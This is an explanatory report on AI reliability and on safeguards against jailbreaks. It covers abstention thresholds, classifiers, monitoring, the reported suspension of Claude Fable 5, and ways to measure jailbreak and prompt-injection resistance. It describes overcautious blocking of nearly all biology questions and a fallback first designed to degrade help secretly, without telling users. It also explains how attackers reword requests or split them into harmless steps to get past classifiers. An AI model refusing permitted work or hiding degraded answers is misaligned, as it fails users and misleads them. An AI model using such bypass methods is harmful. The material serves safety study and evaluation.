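Other methods train the model to decline by itself, for example by giving it 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for an error. Zhang and colleagues found that this makes coverage, the share of questions the model answers, hard to change. Retraining with different rewards for declining moved coverage by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings. Training a model only for accuracy and then applying a separate threshold gave an average error rate 1.5 points lower at the same coverage. The stronger reason to prefer a separate threshold is that a hospital can set a strict one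 for questions about drug doses and a loose one for questions about visiting hours.

However, a separate selector may not work on new kinds of questions. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained one to decide which of a model's answers to release. Compared with using the model's own calibrated confidence, the selector raised the share of trivia questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, without further adjustment, it scored worse than a system that declined everything.

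Ordinary training can make models less willing to decline. Developers often reward a model for a correct final answer regardless of its reasoning. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) found that six open models learned false statements from their own rewarded reasoning, even statements they had later retracted. In multiple-choice tests, the models' recall of these falsehoods rose by 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 points for falsehoods not used in training. The models also became, on average, 7.23% less likely to abstain on the related questions.

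### Giving models sources to read

Declining reduces errors by giving fewer answers, but supplying sources can improve the answers themselves. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a system searches for relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question. Chen and colleagues found that this consistently improved answers. Given the right Wikipedia page, a small model wrote biographies of little-known people about as well as GPT-5.1 did with the same help. The researchers assumed that the search had found the right page, but finding it is often the difficult part.

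*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations about law, medicine, research and coding. The questions were deliberately difficult, and a claim counted as a hallucination if its source did not exist or did not support it. Web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from about 60% to about 30%. Many of the remaining errors cited real sources. One model wrote that the SimpleQA test covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper, but that paper says the answers should not change over time.

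Documents that lack the answer can make a model less cautious. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that models abstained less when given extra material to read, and often hallucinated when that material was insufficient. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), researchers asked open models for facts missing from the documents supplied. GLM-4.5 invented an answer 2.1% of the time, and Llama 3.1 70B 38.8% of the time. GLM-4.5 also answered 96.7% of questions correctly when the fact was present, so its low rate of invention did not come from declining everything.

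### Errors made with high confidence

A threshold cannot stop a wrong answer given with high confidence. In Sánchez's test, when the six models also had to search through irrelevant files, 72% of their wrong answers came with a stated confidence of at least 80%. The figure fell to about 50% under more lenient grading. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) cites audits of models that interpret brain scans, in which the average confidence on wrong answers was between 82% and 97%.

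More knowledge does not necessarily prevent these errors. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) showed that models sometimes hallucinate with high certainty on questions they can answer correctly in other circumstances. *HACK* (2025) found that between 9% and 43% of hallucinations on such questions had high certainty, depending on the model and how certainty was measured.

In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026), a system that gave a recommendation only when its confidence was at least 95% covered just 14% of cases in one patient group, and 3% of those recommendations were wrong. Results can be better on easier tasks. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports six errors among 819 answers that a decision model called Jev gave with at least 97% confidence, or about 7 per 1,000. That rate would be excellent for many purposes,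 but a hospital that could accept only one error per 1,000 answers would still have to catch about six of those seven, with little help from Jev's confidence scores.

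## How safeguards against jailbreaks work and why they can be bypassed

A confidence threshold does not protect against jailbreaks, because the answer an attacker wants is usually correct. Developers use layers of other safeguards. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers on requests and answers, limit who can use the most capable versions, and look for misuse afterwards. Every layer misses some attacks, and making a layer stricter usually also blocks more harmless requests. In June 2026, ordinary users lost all access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for more than two weeks because of a report of a single gap in these layers.

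### Refusal training

Models learn to refuse during the training that follows pre-training. This works well on plain requests for dangerous help and doesn't require a separate system running with every question. It also blocks few harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that the model itself very rarely refused benign prompts on sensitive subjects.

Refusal training changes how a model responds, but the dangerous knowledge stays in the model. A request that differs enough from the training examples may still get an answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested refusal training with a sample of prompts people had written to try to break one of Anthropic's systems. The prompts drew out harmful detail about 16% of the time from a version with no refusal training, and about 14% from a version with it. Adding a classifier that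 screens requests cut the figure to 2%, and adding another that screens answers cut it to 0.5%.

The comparison somewhat understates the benefit of refusal training, which would have been larger with plain requests. The testers were trying to get past classifiers, and they often reworded their questions until they were asking for something milder. That is probably why even the version with no refusal training seldom gave harmful detail.

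This layer's strength also varies between versions of a model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, the underlying model responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did.

### Classifiers on requests and answers

A classifier is a smaller system that labels a request or an answer as allowed or blocked. Sharma and colleagues built two from a *constitution*, a set of written rules that list permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explanations of school chemistry and restrict help with buying controlled chemicals. A language model without refusal training used these rules to write many example requests and answers. The researchers translated and reworded the examples to produce more, then trained the classifiers on the full set.

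One classifier checks the request. The other scores the answer as the model writes it, estimating after each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. It cannot take back text the user has already seen, so a delay can let harmful text through. During testing, a software fault let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made it appear that one participant had found a universal jailbreak.

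Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the first version without finding a universal jailbreak, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and required 23.7% more computation. However, the testers had not attacked this version, so their results are not direct evidence that it is robust. It also covered only chemical weapons. With rules for the original, wider set of weapons, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic.

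*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that judges a request and its answer together. The older classifier for answers saw only the answer, so it could miss one whose meaning was clear only alongside the question. The new classifier was more robust but used about 50% more compute, so the researchers put a lighter one in front of it. The lighter classifier checks every exchange and passes on about 10%. Oversensitivity matters less at this stage because a flagged exchange gets a second check instead of a refusal. If the lighter classifier uses a third as much compute as the heavier one, running both in this way uses 0.33 + 0.10, or about 43% of the compute needed to run the heavier one on everything.

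The final version also uses probes, which add almost no compute. It flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used one fortieth as much compute as the single classifier that judged requests and answers together. Given the 2025 overhead of 23.7%, that is roughly 1% of the compute used to run the main model (23.7% × 1.5 ÷ 40).

Even at a block rate of 0.05%, most of the requests the system blocks are probably harmless. The system would block 500 requests in every million, so if ten in every million were dangerous, at least 490 of the blocks would be false positives.

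Classifiers do worst against requests that look innocent, including a series of individually harmless requests that add up to something dangerous. But classifiers can make an attack less useful even when it succeeds. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions using two methods of getting past the older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one method and to 32.3% with the other. The gap between the two is worrying because it suggests that attackers could find a method that reduces accuracy even less.

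### Access limits

Some requests are dangerous only when they come from the wrong person, so a developer can check who is asking. Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 is for the public and has the full set of classifiers. Mythos 5 has some of the classifiers removed. At launch, only members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software, could use Mythos 5. Anthropic has since started a similar verification programme for life scientists.

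Access limits fail when someone misuses a legitimate account or gets in without one. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) mentions that in April, outsiders used information from a data breach to reach the restricted Mythos model. Access limits also keep out people with good reasons for access, such as a biologist whose employer has not yet joined the programme.

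Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so the limit on Mythos is only as strong as the classifiers on Fable. Anyone who gets completely past those classifiers effectively has Mythos.

### Monitoring after the fact

The last layer checks past conversations for misuse. It can find patterns that no single request reveals, and it can be more sensitive than a blocking classifier because a false alarm does not interrupt anyone's work.

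*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June. After Claude replies, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. The assessment covers whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused and how urgently a person should review the conversation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

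At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false alarms, so reviewers depend heavily on the urgency score. The 78% measures agreement with another automated system, so it does not reflect misuse that both miss. This is a risk because a request that misled the model when it answered may mislead it again when it assesses the conversation. However, Zhang and colleagues report that the method found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

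Monitoring for misuse requires records, so Anthropic made customers of Fable 5 accept 30 days' storage of their conversations, which it said it would use only for safety. Some refused, including the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test. It declined to run its verified evaluation because that would have meant handing over its private questions. A law firm or hospital might have similar objections. In November, Anthropic began a public beta of a system for such customers that looks for misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*).

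This layer's main weakness is that it acts late. It can interrupt a hacking campaign that needs thousands of requests, but it cannot take back dangerous instructions that someone has already copied. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance and fraud. Only one, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. This is mildly encouraging, but Fable 5 had been available for only about two months of that period, and the report covers only misuse that Anthropic detected.

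### Why gaps remain

Different layers of safeguards can miss the same attacks. Wording that hides the purpose of a request from a classifier may also hide it from the model and from the monitoring system. If four layers each missed one attack in ten and their misses were unrelated, only one attack in 10,000 would get past all four. Because real misses are related, the share that gets through is higher. An attacker can also keep trying until something passes every layer.

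Developers cannot test every possible request in advance. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of just 100 tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to check. Classifiers instead learn general patterns, which can help them catch attacks they were not trained on. The improved system of Sharma and colleagues blocked over 95% of 5,681 attack attempts that used methods missing from its training examples, compared with 14% for refusal training alone. But an attacker needs only one successful attempt, and can concentrate on the methods that work.

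Harmful and harmless requests also overlap. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Researchers developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. In cybersecurity, a defender has to find a flaw before repairing it, just as an attacker has to find it before exploiting it. If two people send the same words for opposite reasons, no classifier that reads only those words can tell them apart.

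The third difficulty is that a filter is usually weaker than the model it guards. Filters have to check a lot of traffic cheaply, so developers make them small, even though Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers were consistently more robust. A filter as capable as the model would cost about as much to run, and developers would also have to make sure the filter itself was safe.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some language models, a filter cannot tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones if it runs much faster than the model. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to create but cannot be solved without a set amount of computation.

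The theorem proves that such models exist, but Ball and colleagues accept that the one they construct may be contrived, so the theorem does not show that any commercial model has this gap. It also applies to weak external filters, which have no access to the model's internals. Probes have some of that access and self-assessment uses the full model, so neither is a filter of this type. The result is a reason to prefer these two safeguards, though it does not prove that they work.

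### The safety margin

A classifier scores each request for potential harm, and the developer chooses the score at which the system blocks a request. Setting this threshold low creates a *safety margin*, a band of probably harmless requests that the system blocks anyway so that fewer harmful ones get through.

How wide the margin should be depends on the stakes. Write p for the probability that a request is harmful, H for the damage done by answering a harmful request, and C for the cost of blocking a harmless one. Answering costs p × H on average, while blocking costs (1 − p) × C. Blocking is the better choice when

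p > C/(C + H)

As with the penalty for wrong answers, a more serious error calls for a stricter threshold. For a biological weapon, H might be a million times C or more. The developer should then block anything with more than about a one in a million chance of being harmful, which would include most technical questions about viruses. But H should include only the extra damage the model makes possible. If an attacker can get the same help from a textbook or a weaker model, H is small and a strict threshold prevents little harm.

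The margin also limits the harm from minor jailbreaks. When the margin is wide, wording that slightly shifts the boundary of what the model refuses will let through only requests that the developer would have been fairly happy to answer. Without a margin, the same wording would let through harmful requests.

Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than any earlier model, and at first blocked almost all biology questions. To soften the effect, it added a *fallback* in its own apps. When a classifier is triggered, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

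| System | Topics covered | Use affected | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 44% of traffic refused | Not comparable |
| Improved 2025 version | Chemical weapons | 0.38 points more refusals | 23.7% |
| January 2026 successor | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 0.05% of traffic flagged | Roughly 1%, by the estimate above |
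| Fable 5 at launch | Cybersecurity, most biology and chemistry, copying of the model, frontier AI development | Fallback in under 5% of sessions | Not comparable |

A session can contain many requests, so the last figure is not directly comparable with the others. Even so, better classifiers did not steadily reduce interruptions. As the models became more capable, Anthropic chose to block much broader subjects, which offset much of the improvement.

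The safeguards also affect some users far more than the average of under 5% suggests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in outside tests, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks in Artificial Analysis' main index and about 35% of those in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. It also cites Vals AI, which found that the model refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. When Vals counted refusals as failures, Fable 5's overall score barely moved, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on the graduate science test GPQA Diamond fell from 93% to 56%. A biologist using Fable 5 would mostly have received answers from Opus 4.8 at a higher price, while an accountant might never have noticed the safeguards.

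A fallback is much less dangerous if the user knows about it. Anthropic first designed Fable 5 to give less effective help with frontier AI development without the user knowing. Willison describes a "huge outcry", after which Anthropic apologised and made these fallbacks visible too. The original design deliberately created what Avižienis and colleagues call unsignalled failures. Even a visible fallback can be easy to miss in automated work. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had done the work.

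The margin has since become more precise. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier with more detail about harmless uses and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Questions about symptoms or lab results now usually reach Fable, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do not. In September, Fable 5.1 had a wider margin for cybersecurity than Fable 5 had at launch, yet produced fewer false positives. Both can be true because Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if it falls outside the area the company intended to block. Harmless requests inside the margin still get weaker answers.

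### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials on Thursday night about a report in which Amazon researchers had got past some of the model's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials. On Friday the government spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that Anthropic was given 90 minutes to do so in one call.

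That evening the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., roughly five hours after the order arrived.

The government was concerned that the bypass gave the public access to Mythos's cyberattack abilities. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks argued that bypassing a cyberweapon's safeguards is serious almost by definition. The government may also have had another motive. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the White House suspected a group linked to China had gained access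 to Mythos, though Anthropic said officials had not raised this in their discussions of the bypass.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers got Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. In Anthropic's view, the technique had reached only into the safety margin.

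Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read the Amazon report, went further. "It's not a jailbreak," she wrote in a post quoted in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026), describing the prompts as the kind that defenders need. By the usual definition it was a jailbreak, since Fable's safeguards were meant to block the request and did not. The main disagreement was about severity, and Anthropic has the better case there, because if eight other models can do the same thing, the extra damage, H, is close to zero. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and had chosen to show Moussouris the report. The tests also show only that these particular results were unremarkable, not that nobody could have taken the technique further.

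While the model was offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said that what still gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure applies to one known technique, which a developer can train a classifier to recognise, and is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks techniques that nobody has reported. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic and several other companies also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

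The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access to Fable returned on July 1. Bove (2026) calls this a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Two months later, Anthropic let all users of Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, which is much of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. This supports the view that the original finding was minor.

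However severe the jailbreak was, people who relied on Fable 5 lost the model for about 18 days because of something other people had done with it. An outage of that length limits availability for the year to about 95%, even if the service has no other failures, and is about 5,000 times the five minutes a year that the 1994 air traffic control contract allowed. A customer could not have predicted it from the model's error rate or from Anthropic's record of keeping its computers running.

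The risk may be greatest for the most capable models. An official told Axios that the government did not see other companies' models as national security threats because they fell short of Mythos, but that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. In a note to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on the nationality of the people who use their AI tools. Anthropic's older models stayed available during the suspension, so companies whose software could switch to Opus 4.8 lost some quality, while those whose software worked only with Fable had to stop.

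## Measuring how hard a system is to attack

When Anthropic and the US government disagreed in June 2026 about how serious the Fable 5 jailbreak was, they had no common scale for comparing it with other jailbreaks. Researchers usually measure resistance to attack by the share of attempts that succeed, the time an expert needs to break in, or the money an attacker must spend. After the dispute, Anthropic proposed a fourth measure, which rates how serious a jailbreak is once someone has found it. All four help compare systems, but the results depend heavily on who is attacking and how.

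### Attack success rate

An attacker's chance of success can depend heavily on the number of attempts. The security company Gray Swan tested three Anthropic models on 19 prompt injection scenarios, and Anthropic published the results in its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. With one attempt, the attacker's chance of success was about 0.1% against each model. With 100 attempts, it was 4.8% against Mythos 5, 6.1% against Mythos Preview and 9.6% against Opus 4.8. A persistent attacker was therefore twice as likely to succeed against Opus 4.8 as against Mythos 5, a difference that doesn't appear in the single-attempt figures.

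The same card describes a harder test that used an attacking program called Shade. Gray Swan had trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios using earlier models, then ran it on the same scenarios with 200 attempts at each. With safeguards on, 0.41% of the attempts succeeded against Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5. If every attempt had an independent 0.41% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be

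1 − (1 − 0.0041)^200 = 56%

and Shade would have broken about 22 of the 40 scenarios. It actually broke 11, or 27.5%.

The formula gives too high a figure here because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. There were about 33 successes in 8,000 attempts, an average of three in each of the 11 broken scenarios and none in the other 29. If attacks never worked in half the scenarios and worked 0.82% of the time in the other half, the average would still be 0.41%, but Shade would break only about 40% of the scenarios. Attackers can also learn from failures, which raises the chance of success, so testers have to measure the rate over many attempts directly.

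A model's vulnerability to attack can vary greatly between settings. VentureBeat reports that a prompt injection attack on the older Claude Opus 4.6, without safeguards, worked 17.8% of the time on a single attempt when the model was operating a computer through its graphical interface. After 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If the attempts without safeguards had been independent, that chance would have passed 99% after 25 attempts. In a coding environment, the attack failed all 200 times.

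The success rate per attempt is the relevant measure for an attacker who hides instructions in one file and never learns the result, because that attacker has only one attempt. An attacker who can buy the same product and practise on it may have thousands of attempts.

The attacker's skill matters as much as the number of attempts. For the Fable 5.1 system card of September 2026, Anthropic had Gray Swan run both the original Shade and a stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks. Both versions had the same scenarios and number of attempts, and the models' protections against prompt injection were switched on.

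| Model | Original attacker: attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Stronger attacker: attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

Sonnet 5's rate rose about 175-fold without any change to the model, and Fable 5.1 moved from third place to first. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker unrealistically well equipped, because real attackers rarely get to train on the exact situation they will face. That objection is reasonable, but it also applies to the original attacker, so there is no obvious reason to treat the lower figures as the realistic ones.

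Researchers also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested three Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests. It counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five judging models agreed it had worked. A study that relied on a single judge would probably report a higher success rate from the same answers.

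### Expert time

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. An expert broke the first system in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

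This is a large improvement, and a novice would presumably have needed much longer than seven hours. But the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and the jailbroken models answered about as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

Time is a more natural measure of difficulty than a success rate. Testing laboratories already rate safes by how many minutes they withstand an expert with tools. But a burglar who opens one safe has to start again on the next, while someone who finds a universal jailbreak can post it online for other people to use in minutes, so the seven hours apply only to the first break-in.

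A single search is also a weak basis for an estimate, because luck affects how long it takes. Suppose experts find jailbreaks at random moments, at a constant average rate. If one search took seven hours, the 95% confidence interval for the average time would run from about two hours to more than 270. If it took 10 minutes, the interval would extend up to about six and a half hours. These ranges overlap, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger than fortyfold. The first system was jailbroken through a publicly known weakness, which is better evidence that the second was stronger.

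The expert time needed to jailbreak a system also varies with the subject and the type of access. The institute often found systems much easier to jailbreak on subjects other than biological misuse, partly because developers build some filters for one subject only. *Open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, took very little time to jailbreak, since the person running one can switch off any filters. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models. The institute attributes most of the variation to how much effort each developer put into its defences.

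Hours spent without success are harder to interpret. The thousands of hours that testers spent on Fable 5 before its release, for example, can't be compared directly with the institute's seven hours. A thousand people who each spend three hours trying the same obvious ideas will learn less than one specialist who spends 3,000 hours developing a new idea.

### Cost

The research nonprofit FAR.AI estimates how much money an attacker needs. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested models from four developers in June and July 2026. They assembled 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, that can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. They tried 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by an experienced attacker.

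The attacks had 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half were technical requests that would be dangerous whoever made them, and half were plainly malicious. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 goals in a domain (75%). To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight goals per domain and dropped it from any domain where it failed on more than half. They then tested the remaining combinations on 24 more goals, with the same pass mark, before using the full set.

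| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

Expertise made a big difference against the weaker models. About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. Against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the expert's combinations did no better than random ones.

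The $58 is the amount spent testing random combinations on Grok 4.5 divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also worked out what it would cost an attacker who needs only one and stops as soon as they find it. Leaving out a correction for near-duplicates, the expected cost is

price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried

The attacker tests each combination on eight requests, then tests the promising ones on another 95. The full 103 requests are enough to be fairly sure that a jailbreak is reliable. Suppose each attempt costs 20 cents, one combination in ten passes the first check, and one in 50 is universal. The attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination and spends $175 to try 50 combinations. Using all 103 requests on every combination would cost $1,030.

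The correction raises the estimated effort of finding a working jailbreak if the jailbreaks are close copies of one another, because it is harder to find one of a tight cluster than one of the same number scattered widely.

By this method, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs from $102 for chemical weapons to $206 for cyberattacks. Skipping the first check raises the chemical figure to $719. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), uses the simpler average and gives $24 for cyberattacks. Cyberattacks are therefore Grok's weakest domain by the simpler average, but the strongest of its four breakable domains by this method. The ranking of the models held under every change of assumptions the researchers tried, so it deserves much more confidence than the dollar amounts.

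The full report does not support the summary's further claim that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain tested. It counts jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain, and it found none for Grok 4.5 in biology.

Even that absence is weaker evidence than it seems, because the grading was automated. Compared with human labels, the grader missed 23.6% of successful jailbreak attempts overall and 33% of those in biology. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only 67% and fall short of the 75% threshold. They cannot have been spread that evenly, since the test found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3, but the grader could easily have missed some for Grok 4.5. It marked only 2.3% of failed attempts as successes, so the jailbreaks the researchers counted are probably real.

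The $14,200 figure for the two strongest models is a statistical lower bound. The researchers found no successful attacks in their sample, but some could still exist. They therefore assumed the highest number that would still leave a 5% chance of finding none, and calculated the cost of finding one. Grok 4.5 has the same bound in biology despite being the weakest model overall, so the bound mostly reflects how much FAR.AI searched.

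The $14,200 figure for Fable 5 also applies only to random search with these techniques. Timm and colleagues left out dynamic attacks, which change in response to the model's answers, because they were too expensive to run at this scale. They note that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, so a dynamic attack could conceivably break Fable 5 for less.

The estimates include only the price of queries. They are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so an attack would cost most people more. They also leave out the risk that the developer will notice thousands of suspicious requests and close the account. FAR.AI therefore recommends using the amounts to compare models, not to predict what an attacker would pay.

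The test also did not check whether the answers were accurate. Jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, as they did with Opus 4, but Timm and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which this effect disappeared as models became more capable. If that finding holds up, developers cannot count on jailbroken answers being poor.

The gap between models may be the most worrying result. If Fable 5 refuses to help an attacker, they can go to Grok 4.5, so for any task that both models can do, getting help costs closer to $58 than to $14,200. Stronger safeguards on Fable 5 still protect against misuse of abilities that only Fable has.

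### Severity

Success rate, time and cost can measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, but not how much an attacker gains from it. Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale after Fable 5 returned to service, and is developing it with the companies in Project Glasswing. The scale covers only cybersecurity and rates a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What raises the score |
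|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | It works on more kinds of target and task |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes less effort and skill to turn into a working attack |
| Discoverability | It is easier to obtain, with the top score for one that is already public |

The sum of the four scores places a jailbreak at one of five levels: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one before. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or well known it is.

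Capability gain depends on what other tools are available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a dangerous flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have helped attackers a great deal and scored high. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that produced the same result would be CJS-0.

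A score can also rise. A jailbreak that a trusted researcher reports in confidence may score zero for discoverability, but it gets the maximum if someone posts it online the next day.

Because the scores are added up, a jailbreak that gives attackers only a little help but is broad, easy to use and public could score as high as one that gives them expert abilities but is narrow and hard to obtain. Anthropic partly allows for this drawback by treating the total as a minimum. Reviewers may raise the level, for example if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it.

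With this scale, the two sides in June could have argued about something specific. Based on Anthropic's evidence that eight other models could do the same thing, the Fable 5 jailbreak would probably have been rated CJS-0. But a developer grading a jailbreak of its own product has an interest in a low score, so a scale like this would be more useful if an outside body did the scoring.

### Prompt injection against honest users

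A hospital or bank may trust its staff not to jailbreak a model, but it cannot control everything the model reads, so prompt injection is often the more relevant attack.

Gray Swan's newer benchmark, created with the UK and US government AI institutes and several developers, has 37 scenarios in which an attacker tries to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leak private data, delete files or send money. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks from public competitions, favouring those that had worked on several models. In the September results, an attacker's chance of success against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. For Fable 5, the figures were 0.6% and 6.5%. With 15 attempts, the chance was 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others.

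These differences are large enough to matter when choosing a model for an agent. Anthropic chose to publish the comparison, but Gray Swan ran the tests, and it tested the Claude models without their special protections against prompt injection.

The exact figures are less stable than the ranking suggests. According to The Decoder, earlier results on this benchmark gave rates after 15 attempts of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5. In September they were 4.8% and 6.5%, but those results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and included answers from fallback models.

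The kind of work that appears riskiest can depend on the test. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when operating a computer through its graphical interface, where attacks had a 4.1% success rate after 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% for coding. In the tests with the original Shade, 2.05% of attempts succeeded in coding and 0.07% on the graphical interface.

The coding results also show that a safeguard against one kind of attack can weaken a system against another. Fable's cybersecurity classifier, which is meant to stop users from misusing the model, flagged most of the test requests and passed them to the older Opus 4.8. In the original Shade test, Opus 4.8 gave 99% of the valid responses to requests sent to Fable 5, which largely explains why Fable 5's attack success rate was higher than the June figure for Mythos 5. When the stronger version of Shade attacked Fable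 5.1 without prompt injection protections, it succeeded only against the fallback model and never on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. On Gray Swan's benchmark, by contrast, the fallback made little difference. A company that chooses Fable for its resistance to prompt injection should therefore test the whole product, including any fallback model, on the company's own work.
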